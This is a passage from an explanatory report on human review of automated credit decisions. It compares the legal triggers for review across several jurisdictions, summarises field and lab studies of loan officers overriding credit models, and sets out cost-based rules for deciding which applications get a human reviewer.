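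A court could also change the date. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted that a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI might delay the act. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* adds that a federal executive order challenging state AI laws has complicated the situation. As of 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still treated 1 January as the start date.

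Applicants can't sue under the act itself. Only the attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030, a lender will usually get 60 days to correct a violation if the attorney general considers a cure possible, but lenders that knowingly or repeatedly break the law can lose that chance. Lenders must also keep the records needed to show compliance for at least three years after a decision.

### Do banks have an exemption in Colorado?

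Banks have no general exemption from Colorado's new AI law. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) explains that the 2024 law conditionally exempted some federally regulated firms and that the legislature removed those exemptions. The new act makes special arrangements for insurers and for organisations under federal health-privacy law, but gives banks much less.

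Colorado law doesn't require anyone to disclose nonpublic personal information if doing so would violate the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (GLBA), the federal law on financial privacy. This limits what a lender may disclose, for instance about a co-borrower, but doesn't change its duty to offer a review.

Under another provision, a lender that sends the notices required by ECOA and, where it applies, the Fair Credit Reporting Act doesn't need to send a separate Colorado notice if those notices also meet Colorado's requirements. An ordinary Regulation B letter won't meet them, because it need not describe the system's role or mention human review, but the lender can add a short statement and instructions to it.

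The right to correct data is less certain for banks. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks will have to give people a way to correct inaccuracies. But the act requires lenders to handle corrections consistently with Colorado's existing privacy law, which exempts financial institutions covered by the GLBA. For corrections, the act sets aside some of the privacy law's exemptions, but apparently not the one for financial institutions. A bank could therefore argue that it owes an applicant a review but not a correction. The argument would gain the bank little, because a reviewer who considers the payslip must take account of the correct income anyway.

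### California asks whether technology replaces the person

California's regulations on automated decisions under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) also start to bind businesses on 1 January 2027. They cover lending, among other fields, but only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan explains that this means a business uses the technology's output to make a significant decision without human involvement.

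Human involvement counts only if the reviewer understands what the output means and how to use it, analyses it alongside other relevant information, and is free to change the decision as a result. An officer who compares the payslip with the bank statement takes the decision out of the regulations, but one who signs after 40 seconds does not, because signing involves no analysis. This difference between the officers would not affect whether Colorado's act applies, provided that the recommendation materially influenced both of them.

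Under California's rules, a business must notify covered applicants before it uses the technology, and they can ask how it processed their information. The business must generally also either let them opt out in favour of another process or let them appeal the decision to a human reviewer who can overturn it. If 5% of the invented lender's 10,000 applicants opted out, it would have to make 500 decisions manually, which would take 375 hours at 45 minutes each. If 5% of its 2,000 automatic refusals were appealed, the reviews would take 75 hours, so most lenders would presumably choose to offer appeals.

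In practice, few applicants for ordinary consumer loans will get either, because the CCPA exempts personal information that a company collects or uses subject to the GLBA. That includes the information a person gives a lender when applying for a personal or household loan, even if the lender rejects the application. The exemption covers data, not whole institutions, so a bank must still follow the regulations for other data, such as its job applicants'. It may also have to follow them when a sole trader applies for business credit, because the GLBA protects only people who seek financial products for personal, family or household purposes.

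Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026) predicts that Colorado's rules will shape AI policy more widely because they cover data sets that California's rules exempt. The difference is large for consumer credit. Under state law, an applicant refused by a bank in Denver can ask for human review, while an applicant given the same refusal in Los Angeles usually can't. A smaller difference is that California's regulations bind only businesses that meet at least one CCPA threshold, such as annual revenue of about $28 million, while Colorado's act has no minimum business size.

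### China leaves the trigger to the bank

China's rule on manual review concerns a bank's control of risk more than an applicant's rights. In July 2020, the country's banking regulator, the China Banking and Insurance Regulatory Commission, issued interim measures on internet loans, which banks assess and grant mainly online using data and risk models. The measures require a bank to set up manual review and verification as a necessary supplement to automatic approval by those models. The bank must also define the conditions that trigger a manual review and set reasonable procedures for it.

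Chinese banks must therefore have a manual review process, but they don't have to use it for every application. The regulator doesn't prescribe a loan size, a score band or a refusal as the trigger. A bank with the invented lender's system could send an application to an officer whenever the income on the payslip differs from the salary on the bank statement by more than 10%. The officer would then see the misread payslip before the engine used it, without the applicant having to complain.

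A bank that sets its own trigger for human review could also choose one that protects few applicants. If it reviewed only the largest loans, it would have a written condition and a working procedure, but someone applying for a small loan could still be refused because the model misread a payslip. A supervisor would therefore have to check whether the trigger matches the model's likely errors, not just whether one exists.

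The regulator tightened related rules in notices in 2021, 2022 and 2025. The notices focused on joint lending, the technology platforms that find borrowers for banks, and keeping core risk control inside the bank. They added to the 2020 measures and left manual review in place. The National Financial Regulatory Administration took over the commission's work in 2023, so any current amendments would be under the new regulator's name.

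China's Personal Information Protection Law has been in force since November 2021. Under Article 24, when an automated decision has a major effect on applicants' rights and interests, they can demand an explanation and refuse a decision made solely by automated means. Automated decisions must also be transparent, fair and impartial, and may not impose unreasonable differences between people in price or other terms.

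Article 24 resembles Article 22 of the GDPR, but it takes effect when an individual objects and has no exception for decisions necessary for a contract. It is also less specific about what must follow an objection. A right to refuse an automated decision implies that the lender must decide another way, but the article sets no deadline and doesn't define an adequate human review. A bank could use its existing procedure under the 2020 measures if it adds an applicant's objection to the list of triggers.

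### In Brazil, software may review software

Article 20 of Brazil's General Data Protection Law (LGPD) originally let people request human review of decisions that affected their interests and were based solely on automated processing. The 2018 text expressly included decisions that define someone's credit profile.

Brazil's government removed the words "by a natural person" through a provisional measure at the end of 2018. In 2019, while turning that measure into permanent law, Congress tried to restore human review in a more flexible form that let the data-protection authority adjust the duty to a company's size and the risks. The president vetoed the provision, and Congress let the veto stand. The law therefore kept the right to a review without requiring a person to carry it out.

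Credit was central to the veto. The president's official reasons were that compulsory human review would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of start-ups, and would affect how financial institutions analyse credit risk. The president also predicted less credit for consumers and even effects on inflation. The concern about cost is reasonable for a lender that decides in seconds and earns little on each loan. It is weaker if review happens only on request, since reviewing the 5% of refused applicants in the Colorado example would take less than one employee's working time.

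A Brazilian lender can thus answer a request for review by running the application again. If the second run uses the stored income of €2,400, it will refuse the applicant for the same reason and miss the error. A different program that reads the payslip again and compares it with the bank statement would find the error. That automated review would help this applicant more than a review by an employee who looks only at the summary screen, so where the reviewer's information comes from can matter more than whether the reviewer is human.

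Applicants can also request clear information about the criteria and procedures behind the decision, except for trade secrets. If a company withholds information as a trade secret, the authority may audit the system for discrimination. A separate 2011 law on registers of people's repayment history gives registered consumers a similar right to have a decision made exclusively by automated means reviewed by whoever consulted the register. It doesn't mention a human reviewer either.

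Brazil's AI bill, number 2338 of 2023, could bring back human review for some uses of AI, along with rights to an explanation and to contest decisions. The Senate passed it in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, which can change the text. To know whether these stronger rights apply to them, lenders would need to check whether the bill's list of high-risk systems includes credit scoring. Until both chambers approve a version and it becomes law, Article 20 of the LGPD sets the minimum.

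### South Korea lets applicants correct the calculation

Article 36-2 of South Korea's Credit Information Use and Protection Act, in force since August 2020, lets people ask a lender or credit-rating company whether it evaluated them automatically. They can also ask for the result, the main criteria and an outline of the underlying information. The act defines an evaluation as automated if no employee takes part and computers alone process the information.

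The applicant can then submit favourable information, ask for inaccurate information to be corrected or deleted, and request a new calculation. This may be enough for the person with the misread payslip. The explanation could show the misread income of €2,400, the payslip would prove €4,200, and the recalculated debt ratio would be 25%. Somebody would have to accept the correction, but no officer would need to exercise judgment.

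Recalculation helps much less when someone receives a poor score based on correct data. The applicant who moves often because a well-paid job requires it can confirm every address and receive the same score. That applicant needs a person who can consider the reason for the moves. The act allows people to submit favourable information, but a new calculation can use it only if the model accepts that kind of information. The company may also decline a request in some circumstances, such as when complying would make it difficult to establish or maintain the transaction.

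Since March 2024, South Korea's general privacy law has also let people refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights or duties, or ask for an explanation of it. If the refusal is valid, the company must stop applying the decision or take measures such as having a person process the case again. But the right to refuse doesn't apply when the decision is based on consent, a legal requirement or a contract, so a loan applicant will often be able to get only an explanation.

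South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, regulates the AI system rather than the individual refusal of credit. It lists loan screening among the uses that can make a system "high-impact", because the result can significantly affect a person's rights and duties. Companies responsible for a high-impact system must manage its risks, prepare explanations of its results and main criteria as far as technically possible, protect users, have people manage and supervise the system, and keep documentation.

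A risk team that monitors the engine may satisfy this human oversight duty without opening individual files, as under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. The statutory definition of high-impact AI doesn't require full automation, so a system that only recommends refusals can qualify. Government guidance can still affect how the ministry applies that definition, and a lender may ask the ministry to confirm whether a particular system is high-impact.

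### Comparing what sets off each duty

| Rule | What triggers it | What follows | Must a person examine the case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Regulation B | An adverse result | Specific reasons, or notice of the right to them | No |
| Colorado's act | An adverse outcome that the system materially influenced, then a request | Correction and reconsideration | Yes, where commercially reasonable |
| California's regulations | A significant decision without human involvement, outside exempt data | An opt-out or an appeal | Yes, if the business offers appeals |
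| China's internet-loan measures | A condition that the bank defines | Manual review | Yes, when the condition applies |
| China's privacy law | A solely automated decision with a major effect, then an objection | An explanation and a right to refuse the decision | Implied after a refusal, but without a detailed standard |
| Brazil's LGPD | A solely automated decision, then a request | A review | No |
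| South Korea's credit-information act | An automated evaluation, then a request | An explanation, correction and recalculation | No |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Use of a high-impact system | Human supervision of the system | Not for each application |

Of the triggers for human review, an adverse result is the easiest to verify, because the lender knows whom it refused, but it misses applicants whom the software wrongly approved. If the payslip reader misreads €2,400 as €4,200, the borrower gets the loan and has no refusal to contest. Of the rules in the table, China's internet-loan measures are best suited to catching this error before the bank pays out, provided the bank's chosen condition for review covers mismatched incomes.

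If only fully automated decisions qualify for human review, a lender has a reason to have an officer sign each one. The invented lender's officers sign 1,782 refusals that follow the system's recommendation. Under the California and Brazilian rules, the right to review depends on whether the officers really made those decisions, and a superficial reading would leave 1,782 people without a review. Colorado's rule largely avoids that argument because it depends on whether the system's output influenced the result. Lenders can still dispute what counts as material influence, and the attorney general's department put forward two possible standards for deciding when an output is more than a minimal factor, according to Law Week Colorado's *Colorado AG issues notice of public hearing on AI, chatbots*.

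Reviewing decisions only on request keeps costs down, but the applicants who ask aren't necessarily those the lender treated worst. An applicant whose letter lists only "debt ratio" has little reason to request a review, so a lender that reports few requests may have a good model or uninformative letters.

A lender can combine these triggers without breaking any of the rules. It could send applications with mismatched incomes to an officer before deciding, as China's measures allow, state the income in every refusal letter, and give anyone who objects a reviewer who meets Colorado's definition. The mismatch check would probably prevent the refusal of the applicant with the misread payslip. The applicant who moves often would pass that check and still need the reviewer.

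## Judging whether human review improves credit decisions

Laws that give applicants a human reviewer are based on the assumption that review helps, which it could do in three ways. It could make decisions more accurate, so that fewer borrowers default and the lender turns away fewer people who would have repaid. It could make decisions fairer between groups, such as women and men. It could also give applicants a real chance to contest a refusal, which may be worth having even when the result stays the same.

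Field studies of lending mostly measure accuracy, usually through the lender's profit. The largest experiment on discrimination described here used a game with small sums of money, and the experiment on contesting decisions tested consumers, not loan officers. Evidence that loan officers raise a lender's profits therefore doesn't show that they reduce discrimination.

### Officers who overrule the model at a Chinese lender

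The most detailed field evidence comes from Chen and colleagues' study of a small-business lender in Zhejiang province. From 2021 to mid-2023, the company let an AI system decide every application. A regulatory cap on interest rates then made it harder to charge risky borrowers more, and the system rejected so many applicants that the company's growth suffered. Since mid-2023, newly hired loan officers have made the final decisions.

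The system uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend approval or denial, and in both cases it suggests an amount, an interest rate and a term. An officer then meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who took the application. This review is much more thorough than the invented lender's, which takes five minutes per file.

The researchers analysed 18,490 loans that officers approved in 2024. On average, the officers granted larger credit lines than the AI recommended (CNY 161,846 against CNY 126,947) and charged lower interest (14.5% against 18.2%). The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the loans, about 11,300, which the company made only because an officer overruled the AI.

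Nobody can observe how these borrowers would have behaved on the AI's terms, so the researchers had to estimate it. They compared the actual profit on each loan with an estimated profit on the AI's terms:

officers' contribution (%) = 100 × (actual profit − estimated profit on the AI's terms) ÷ amount lent

For example, if a loan of CNY 160,000 earned 13,000 and the AI's terms would have earned 12,000, the officer contributed 0.625%.

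The average contribution depends on one assumption. The slight loss mentioned earlier comes from a December 2025 draft. Chen and colleagues report a slight gain in a May 2026 update, although the number of loans and their actual profit are the same.

| | December 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rate assumed for loans the AI would have denied | The rate the AI suggested for that borrower | The average rate on loans approved in the previous month |
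| Average estimated profit on the AI's terms | CNY 13,377 | CNY 12,109 |
| Average actual profit | CNY 13,153 | CNY 13,153 |
| Officers' average contribution | −0.5% | +0.2% |
| Share of loans on which officers added profit | 52% | 57% |

The newer assumption is more sensible, because a company that denies a loan lends the money to someone else and never earns the high rate the AI set for the denied loan. But when a result is positive or negative depending on which assumption is used, the study can't show whether officers help on average.

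In a discussion of Chen and colleagues, Miao Liu of Boston College questions another assumption, that each borrower would have been just as likely to default on the AI's terms. Suppose the AI recommends CNY 60,000, the officer grants CNY 180,000, and the borrower defaults because the repayments are too high. The method assumes that this borrower would have defaulted on the smaller loan too, so it understates the damage when the larger loan caused the default.

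Liu also points out that the sample contains only approved loans, so the study can't show whether officers were right to turn down any applicants whom the AI would have accepted. The lender's profit also doesn't show whether the 11,300 additional loans left the borrowers better off.

### When the officers helped

The contribution varied widely from loan to loan, and the researchers looked for circumstances associated with higher or lower figures. These are some of the May 2026 estimates, in percentage points of the amount lent.

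| Circumstance | Difference in officers' contribution |
|---|---|
| Officer noted that the borrower's family would support the loan | +0.46 |
| Officer explained a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | +0.44 |
| Officer approved the loan in peak hours | −0.23 |
| Officer requested data that the AI had already processed | −0.48 |
| Officer was behind colleagues in the number of approvals | −0.70 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same hometown | −1.00 |
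| Borrower also had loans from other lenders | −1.47 |

Officers did better when they used "soft information" (facts that are hard to put in a database), such as a son's willingness to help pay the interest. They did worse when they had a personal connection or a target to meet. On a loan of CNY 160,000, the hometown difference is about CNY 1,600.

The researchers treat requests for data that the AI had already processed as a sign of algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount software's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. They illustrate this with the remark "we have better judgement than the model". A request for the original payslip could count as aversion by this measure, even though that is how to catch a misread income, so the finding isn't a good reason for lenders to discourage such requests.

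On 1 July 2024, the company began giving equal weight to the number of loans officers approved and to the default rate when evaluating them. The hometown penalty shrank from 1.57 points in the first half of the year to 0.31 in the second, but the peak-hours penalty grew from almost zero to 0.60. The researchers think that closer attention to quality reduced favouritism and made the work more tiring. Other things may also have changed between the two halves of the year.

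These are correlations, since the company didn't assign soft information or hometowns at random. Liu suspects the benefit of soft information is overstated, because officers may approve a doubtful applicant only when they hear something favourable. Each statistical model tests one circumstance and explains only 1–2% of the variation in the officers' contribution, so the models can't predict whether an officer will improve a particular decision.

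### Missing information and complicated files

An older experiment avoids some of these problems because the researchers randomly chose which lenders got more discretion. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) studied trade credit, in which a supplier lets a business customer pay later. They worked with Credit2B, a platform whose model scores customers and recommends credit limits. Their sample had 428 suppliers and close to 500,000 customers. Half of the suppliers received a slider that let them adjust the recommended limit using their expertise and private information. The others kept the standard display, although they could still lend more or less than the recommended limit.

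The suppliers with the slider moved further from the model's recommendations, and their customers' later payment behaviour and credit scores improved more. Credit risk improved mainly among very opaque customers, namely private firms with no public accounts and no social media presence. For other customers, the extra discretion made no detectable difference. Where suppliers competed hard for a customer, those with the slider took on worse credit risks but won more sales, so they may have accepted the risk deliberately.

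The study appeared in a journal in 2020, and more data has since become available to credit models. It also examined trade credit, which is short-term and tied to a sale of goods. The experiment is therefore better evidence of where discretion can help than of how much it would help a consumer lender today.

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) compared automated and human underwriting of car loans in a randomised experiment. Automated underwriting earned 10.2% more profit, and its default rate was 6.8% lower in relative terms. If 5% of the human-underwritten loans defaulted, for example, about 4.7% of the automated ones would. People and software performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but as loans became riskier and more complex, the human underwriters' results got worse while the algorithm's stayed fairly stable.

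This was partly because the human underwriters had an incentive to underprice loans to win business. Chen and colleagues also describe a 2022 study by Liu, in which a machine-learning model outperformed loan officers at a small-business lender. The officers used fewer of the recorded facts and gave too much weight to the most striking ones. Both studies compare a person with a model, so they don't test a person who reviews a model's recommendation. They still give a lender reason to question sending its most complicated files to people on the assumption that people handle complexity better.

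Together, these studies suggest that a lender should distinguish complicated files from incomplete ones. An applicant with two jobs, five existing loans and a long credit history has a complicated file, but it contains all the facts, and the model can probably combine them better than a tired loan officer. An applicant who moves often because a well-paid job requires it may have a simple file that leaves out a crucial fact, the reason for the moves, which a human reviewer can ask about.

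### Fewer overrides, aimed better

Reviewers may also do better if they can see why the model made its recommendation. In an interview in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), the researcher Tian Lu describes a field experiment in which only some loan evaluators saw the main factors behind the algorithm's advice. Those who saw the factors didn't disagree with the algorithm much more often, but they were more likely to be right when they did.

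According to Lu, evaluators improved decisions when they noticed that the algorithm's factors seemed inconsistent. Wrong rejections fell in Lu's experiment without a significant rise in risky approvals. At the invented lender, an officer might see "low income" among the reasons for rejecting someone whose bank statement shows a monthly salary of €4,200. Evaluators who disagreed with the algorithm too much made decisions worse, because it was already very accurate. Lu gives no figures for these effects in the interview, so their size can't be compared with the results from Zhejiang.

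None of these experiments tested officers who check a language model's advice. The Chinese lender's system uses language models for some of its analysis, but the researchers measured the officers' effect on the system's final recommendation. The system's core methods also include XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. A language model's fluent credit memo might hide the inconsistencies that Lu's evaluators noticed, or make them easier to see by putting them side by side. A lender that gives its officers such memos can't assume that results from older models apply.

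### What oversight did to discrimination

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, working for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023, about half from banking and half from human resources.

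The banking part was a game with real money. Earlier that year, members of the public had played the borrowers. Each received a loan of 100 tokens, worth €4.30. An investment turned the loan into 300 tokens, and the borrower could return any amount to the lender. On average, borrowers returned 108 tokens. The researchers used the results to train two models to predict who would repay well. The "generic" model used gender and nationality, and the "fair" model left them out, which lowered accuracy from 92% to 85%.

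Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, either alone or with advice from one of the models. The researchers told those who received advice whether relying on their model could lead them to discriminate. The bankers' pay depended on how much one of their chosen applicants had returned. The human-resources professionals made similar choices about hiring, based on how well applicants did sums.

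| Advice | Effect of gender on choices | Effect of nationality on choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair model | No clear preference | Bias remained |
| Generic model | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

The professionals followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one. Their oversight did not stop the generic model from turning a preference for women into a preference for men. The fair model removed the gender gap, but the professionals' own preferences influenced their choices as much as they did without AI. Gaudeul and colleagues found that Germans tended to prefer German applicants and Italians to prefer Italians, and leaving nationality out of the model did not change this.

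The professionals often went against the model's advice. Even when it gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. Ignoring the generic model so often probably reduced the effect of its bias. But ignoring advice more or less at random reduces the benefit of good advice just as much, and a lender would get a better result by fixing the model.

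In interviews afterwards, 13 of the participants said they saw themselves as representatives of their employer and put the company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that organisations need to monitor the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions as well as rely on individual overseers.

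Choosing between two strangers in a game is very different from deciding whether one applicant can afford a loan. In some respects, though, the game made discrimination easier to avoid than it would be at a bank. The participants saw two applicants side by side and had a warning about the generic model, while an officer who opens one file at a time has no such comparison or warning.

### Too much trust, or too little?

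People in these studies often trusted the software too little, although the usual reason to doubt human review is automation bias, the tendency to trust software too much. When following the advice would have earned them more, the professionals in Italy and Germany did so only slightly more often than chance. In Zhejiang, officers approved thousands of loans that the AI had recommended denying.

The same person can have both problems. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants overrode the fair model to choose applicants they preferred, and followed the generic model more often when it shared their preferences. An officer who did this would look independent in an override report but would rarely correct the errors that matter.

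These studies also provide little evidence about officers who work in a hurry. The Chinese officers had half an hour with each applicant and could change every term of the loan. The professionals in the game had no queue of files, and they lost money if they chose badly. Nobody in these studies worked like the officer who signed 2,000 refusals, all in line with the score. When officers are short of time and can agree with one click but must write a reason to disagree, automation bias could easily be the bigger problem.

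### Can applicants find the error themselves?

A right to contest a decision helps only if the applicant can tell that something is wrong. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment that tested this with 8,860 adults for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. Participants imagined being the applicant in five invented cases, decided whether to accept or challenge the algorithm's decision in each, and earned money for correct answers.

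Two of the decisions were right and three were wrong refusals. In one refusal, the algorithm used incorrect data, a debt-collection account that the applicant didn't have. In another, it relied on a single factor and ignored an income of £180,000 and other favourable facts. In the third, it failed to consider relevant information, including an income of £280,000.

Participants randomly received one of four explanations. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, and the second listed only the factors it had used and their importance. The third combined elements of both, and the fourth added the exact decision rule to the third. The table shows roughly how many participants judged correctly.

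| Case | All available data | Factors used | Combination | Combination plus rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect data | 92% | 94% | 94% | 92% |
| Reliance on one factor | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Relevant facts ignored | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| All five decisions | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |

More detail about the algorithm's reasoning made people worse at spotting faults in it, and the exact rule had the largest effect. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who see a rule may check whether the algorithm followed it and forget to ask whether the rule makes sense. Yet participants given details of the reasoning were more confident that they could challenge a wrong decision than those who saw only the list of data. A lender that asks customers whether they find its refusal letters helpful could therefore choose a letter that makes faults harder to spot.

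The results are encouraging for the applicant whose monthly income of €4,200 was recorded as €2,400. More than nine in ten participants caught incorrect data under every type of explanation, which supports having the refusal letter state the income used in the decision. Adding the 40% debt-ratio rule might slightly reduce accuracy, but it would tell the applicant why the figure matters. The applicant who moves often is in a harder position, because the letter to that applicant would contain no false fact to find.

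Real applicants would probably do worse than these participants, who knew that the algorithm could make mistakes, saw three wrong decisions out of five, and could challenge a decision with a click. The cases were also artificial. The researchers counted a refusal as wrong if their own simplified model did not predict a missed payment, but a real lender may have other reasons to refuse.

### Who the applicant reaches

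An applicant who finds an error still needs to reach someone who can correct it. In *Human in the Loop im Feld Kreditvergabe*, a case study from the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) examined who can do this in German consumer lending. They held two roundtables and interviewed 19 experts. Ten worked for lenders, and the others included debt advisers, consumer advocates, lawyers, and representatives of SCHUFA and the financial supervisor.

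The researchers found that three groups of staff share the human role in credit decisions. Front-desk employees take the application, help customers avoid mistakes and see the credit score, but they can't change a clear green or red result from the system. Risk analysts decide the yellow cases, and managers set the rules behind all three colours. A customer who complains at the front desk about a red result may therefore be talking to someone who can't change it.

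Human discretion does sometimes affect how an application is handled. In HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), an English summary of the study, an adviser recalls a couple on parental leave who had seemed unlikely to get a mortgage. Their income had fallen for a reason the standard assessment couldn't take into account, but a caseworker found their situation understandable and told the adviser to process the application manually.

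Some of the employees interviewed didn't know whether their system used fixed rules or AI. The experts described rule-based systems and knew of no neural networks in creditworthiness checks. HIIG warns that staff who don't understand a system may accept its recommendations uncritically or question them too much.

Nineteen people's descriptions of how review works can't establish how often it helps. Züger and colleagues acknowledge that practices elsewhere may differ. Their conclusion that human expertise is indispensable also rests partly on the testimony of people who supply it. The parental-leave case illustrates what a person can add, but it doesn't show how many similar couples the bank turned away.

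### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy at the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm even when people follow them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and found that they assume people can catch an algorithm's mistakes and biases, which research suggests people mostly can't do reliably. The policies make it acceptable to use a flawed algorithm without fixing it, because a person is supposedly watching. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

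Green wants to reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a say in whether to approve it.

Green wrote about governments, and public approval doesn't transfer easily to a private lender, though a supervisor could ask for the same evidence. The rest of the argument fits credit well. If the officer with 2,000 signatures had missed a systematic payslip error, the bank could say that a trained employee had approved every refusal. The European experiment supports Green on fairness, since professionals with full authority and an explicit warning didn't prevent discrimination. The evidence on accuracy supports Green less, because discretion improved some lending decisions.

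*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in May 2026 executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board raised related doubts about human review of generative AI. They considered overall accountability more important than a human in the loop. They thought that having people check individual outputs was an inadequate way to manage the technology's risks, and that firms should make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as they would have done before they used it.

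The officials' remarks are neither a rule nor a rejection of human review. According to the law firm Freshfields, the FSB's sound practices describe six forms of human oversight, including some in which a person approves every decision and others in which people handle only exceptions. Accountability for the process also can't replace review of individual cases, because it doesn't help an applicant the bank has already refused.

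### Three replies to Green

One reply is that review fails because organisations design it badly. In Lu's study, evaluators' overrides of the same algorithm improved when they could see its reasons. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) proposes a framework for designing oversight that starts with the task, including its goals, its risks, and what the system does on its own. In its hiring example, the risk is that the system rates applicants below their actual suitability. A lender that wrote down "the reader may understate income" as a risk would know to show officers the payslip. But this reply concedes a good deal to Green, because it makes review worth having only after someone has tested the design.

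A stronger reply is that officers do more than check the algorithm. Green's evidence is mainly about people's ability to recognise a bad recommendation. The adviser who learned about the parental leave, and the suppliers who knew customers with no public accounts, had information that the model lacked, so they could improve the decision without understanding the model. But the conversation that reveals a son's willingness to pay can also reveal a shared hometown, which in Zhejiang was associated with worse decisions. A lender that wants private information from its officers therefore has to make them record it, so that someone else can judge whether it justified the decision or the officer was doing a favour.

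The last reply is that applicants have an interest in being heard that doesn't depend on accuracy. *Better together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, connects human oversight with fairness, understood as accountability and empathy, as well as with preventing bias. Someone refused a mortgage may reasonably want to explain their circumstances to a person who has to listen and answer, even if that person agrees with the software. None of the experiments described here measured how much applicants value being heard.

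Being heard is also the easiest benefit to fake. Suppose the applicant with the misread payslip gets a sympathetic call from a front-desk employee who can't edit the income field. The applicant has been heard and the bank can report that a person handled the complaint, but the refusal stands. Green objects to this kind of reassurance. The reply therefore works only for reviewers who can change the result, and even then it doesn't justify a lender in claiming that its decisions are accurate or fair.

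## Setting review triggers, staffing and regrading

After grading a system, a lender still has to decide which applications a person will review. It can start with the cases in which the law requires review, add those in which review is worth its cost, and then check whether it has enough staff. If it starts with staff numbers instead, it will probably conclude that its current amount of review is right.

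Suppose the invented lender makes consumer loans in an EU country. Every applicant who asks for a review must get one. The lender also needs a GDPR exception for its 2,000 automatic rejections, or an officer must examine each rejection before it goes out. The 1,800 recommended rejections avoid this restriction only if officers really examine them. A UK lender could generally automate both groups and offer review on request.

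The plan includes these reviews however long they take. If 5% of the 3,842 refused applicants ask for one, the lender gets about 192 requests a month. At 45 minutes each, they take 144 hours. The ICO warns in its draft guidance that people who get incomplete information may use their rights unnecessarily, so stating the income in the refusal letter can reduce requests and save review time.

### The routing rule

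For the remaining cases, the lender can compare two expected costs. If it sends out the system's decision unreviewed, the expected cost is the cost of a wrong decision multiplied by the chance that the decision is wrong. If an officer reviews the case first, that chance should fall, but the lender also pays for the review. It should therefore refer a case when:

cost of a wrong decision × reduction in the error rate > cost of the review

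Suppose a wrong rejection costs €600 and a review costs €40, including supervision.

| Rejected application | Error rate without review | Error rate with review | Value of the reduction | Refer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents conflict | 20% | 10% | €600 × 10% = €60 | Yes |
| Documents agree | 8% | 5% | €600 × 3% = €18 | No |

To break even, a review has to lower the error rate by 40 ÷ 600, or 6.7 percentage points. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) sets out the same condition for software that reads financial documents. The paper is theoretical and contains no test results, so a lender has to supply its own figures.

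A decision should count as "wrong" if the lender would have decided differently with correct and complete facts. A refusal isn't wrong just because the applicant would have repaid. If a lender refuses everyone whose estimated chance of default is above 10%, nearly nine in ten of the applicants just above that cut-off would have repaid. Counting all those refusals as errors would make almost any cut-off look unreasonable.

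The €600 depends on whose losses the lender counts. If it counted only its own lost profit, say €200, the review of the conflicting documents would be worth €20 and the lender would skip it. The other €400 is the applicant's loss, such as the extra cost of borrowing elsewhere. Management has to choose that figure, which largely determines how many applicants get a reviewer. A wrong approval needs a separate figure. If one costs €4,000, a review pays for itself by lowering the error rate by one percentage point.

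The reduction also depends on how accurately the officers review. A team that catches 85% of wrong rejections, and never overturns a correct one, is worth its cost once 7.8% of the rejections it reviews are wrong. If the team catches only 20%, then 33% of the rejections must be wrong before it is worth its cost. A lender can measure the catch rate by planting known errors among the cases the team reviews.

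On cost alone, the rule doesn't justify reviewing every recommended rejection. The attentive team described earlier found 18 wrong refusals among 1,800 recommended rejections. Preventing them is worth €10,800, but the reviews, at €40 each, cost €72,000. Where the law doesn't require a review of every recommended rejection, the lender needs triggers that pick out files in which errors are more common.

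### Comparing the triggers

| Trigger | What speaks for it | What it misses or costs |
|---|---|---|
| Every rejection | Refused applicants don't have to know that something is wrong | Officers spend most of their time on correct refusals, and wrong approvals get no review |
| Scores near the cut-off | A small error can change the outcome | Large errors that put an applicant far from the cut-off |
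| Low extraction confidence | Officers see blurred or unusual documents | Figures that the software misreads with high confidence |
| Conflicting documents | It can expose a misreading before the decision | Errors common to both documents, and facts in neither |
| Loan size | The lender's possible loss grows with the amount | Small loans that matter a great deal to the borrower |
| Vulnerable applicants | A wrong decision may do them more harm | The lender may not know who is vulnerable, and review takes time |
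| Random sample | It can find errors that nobody suspected | Almost everyone outside the sample |
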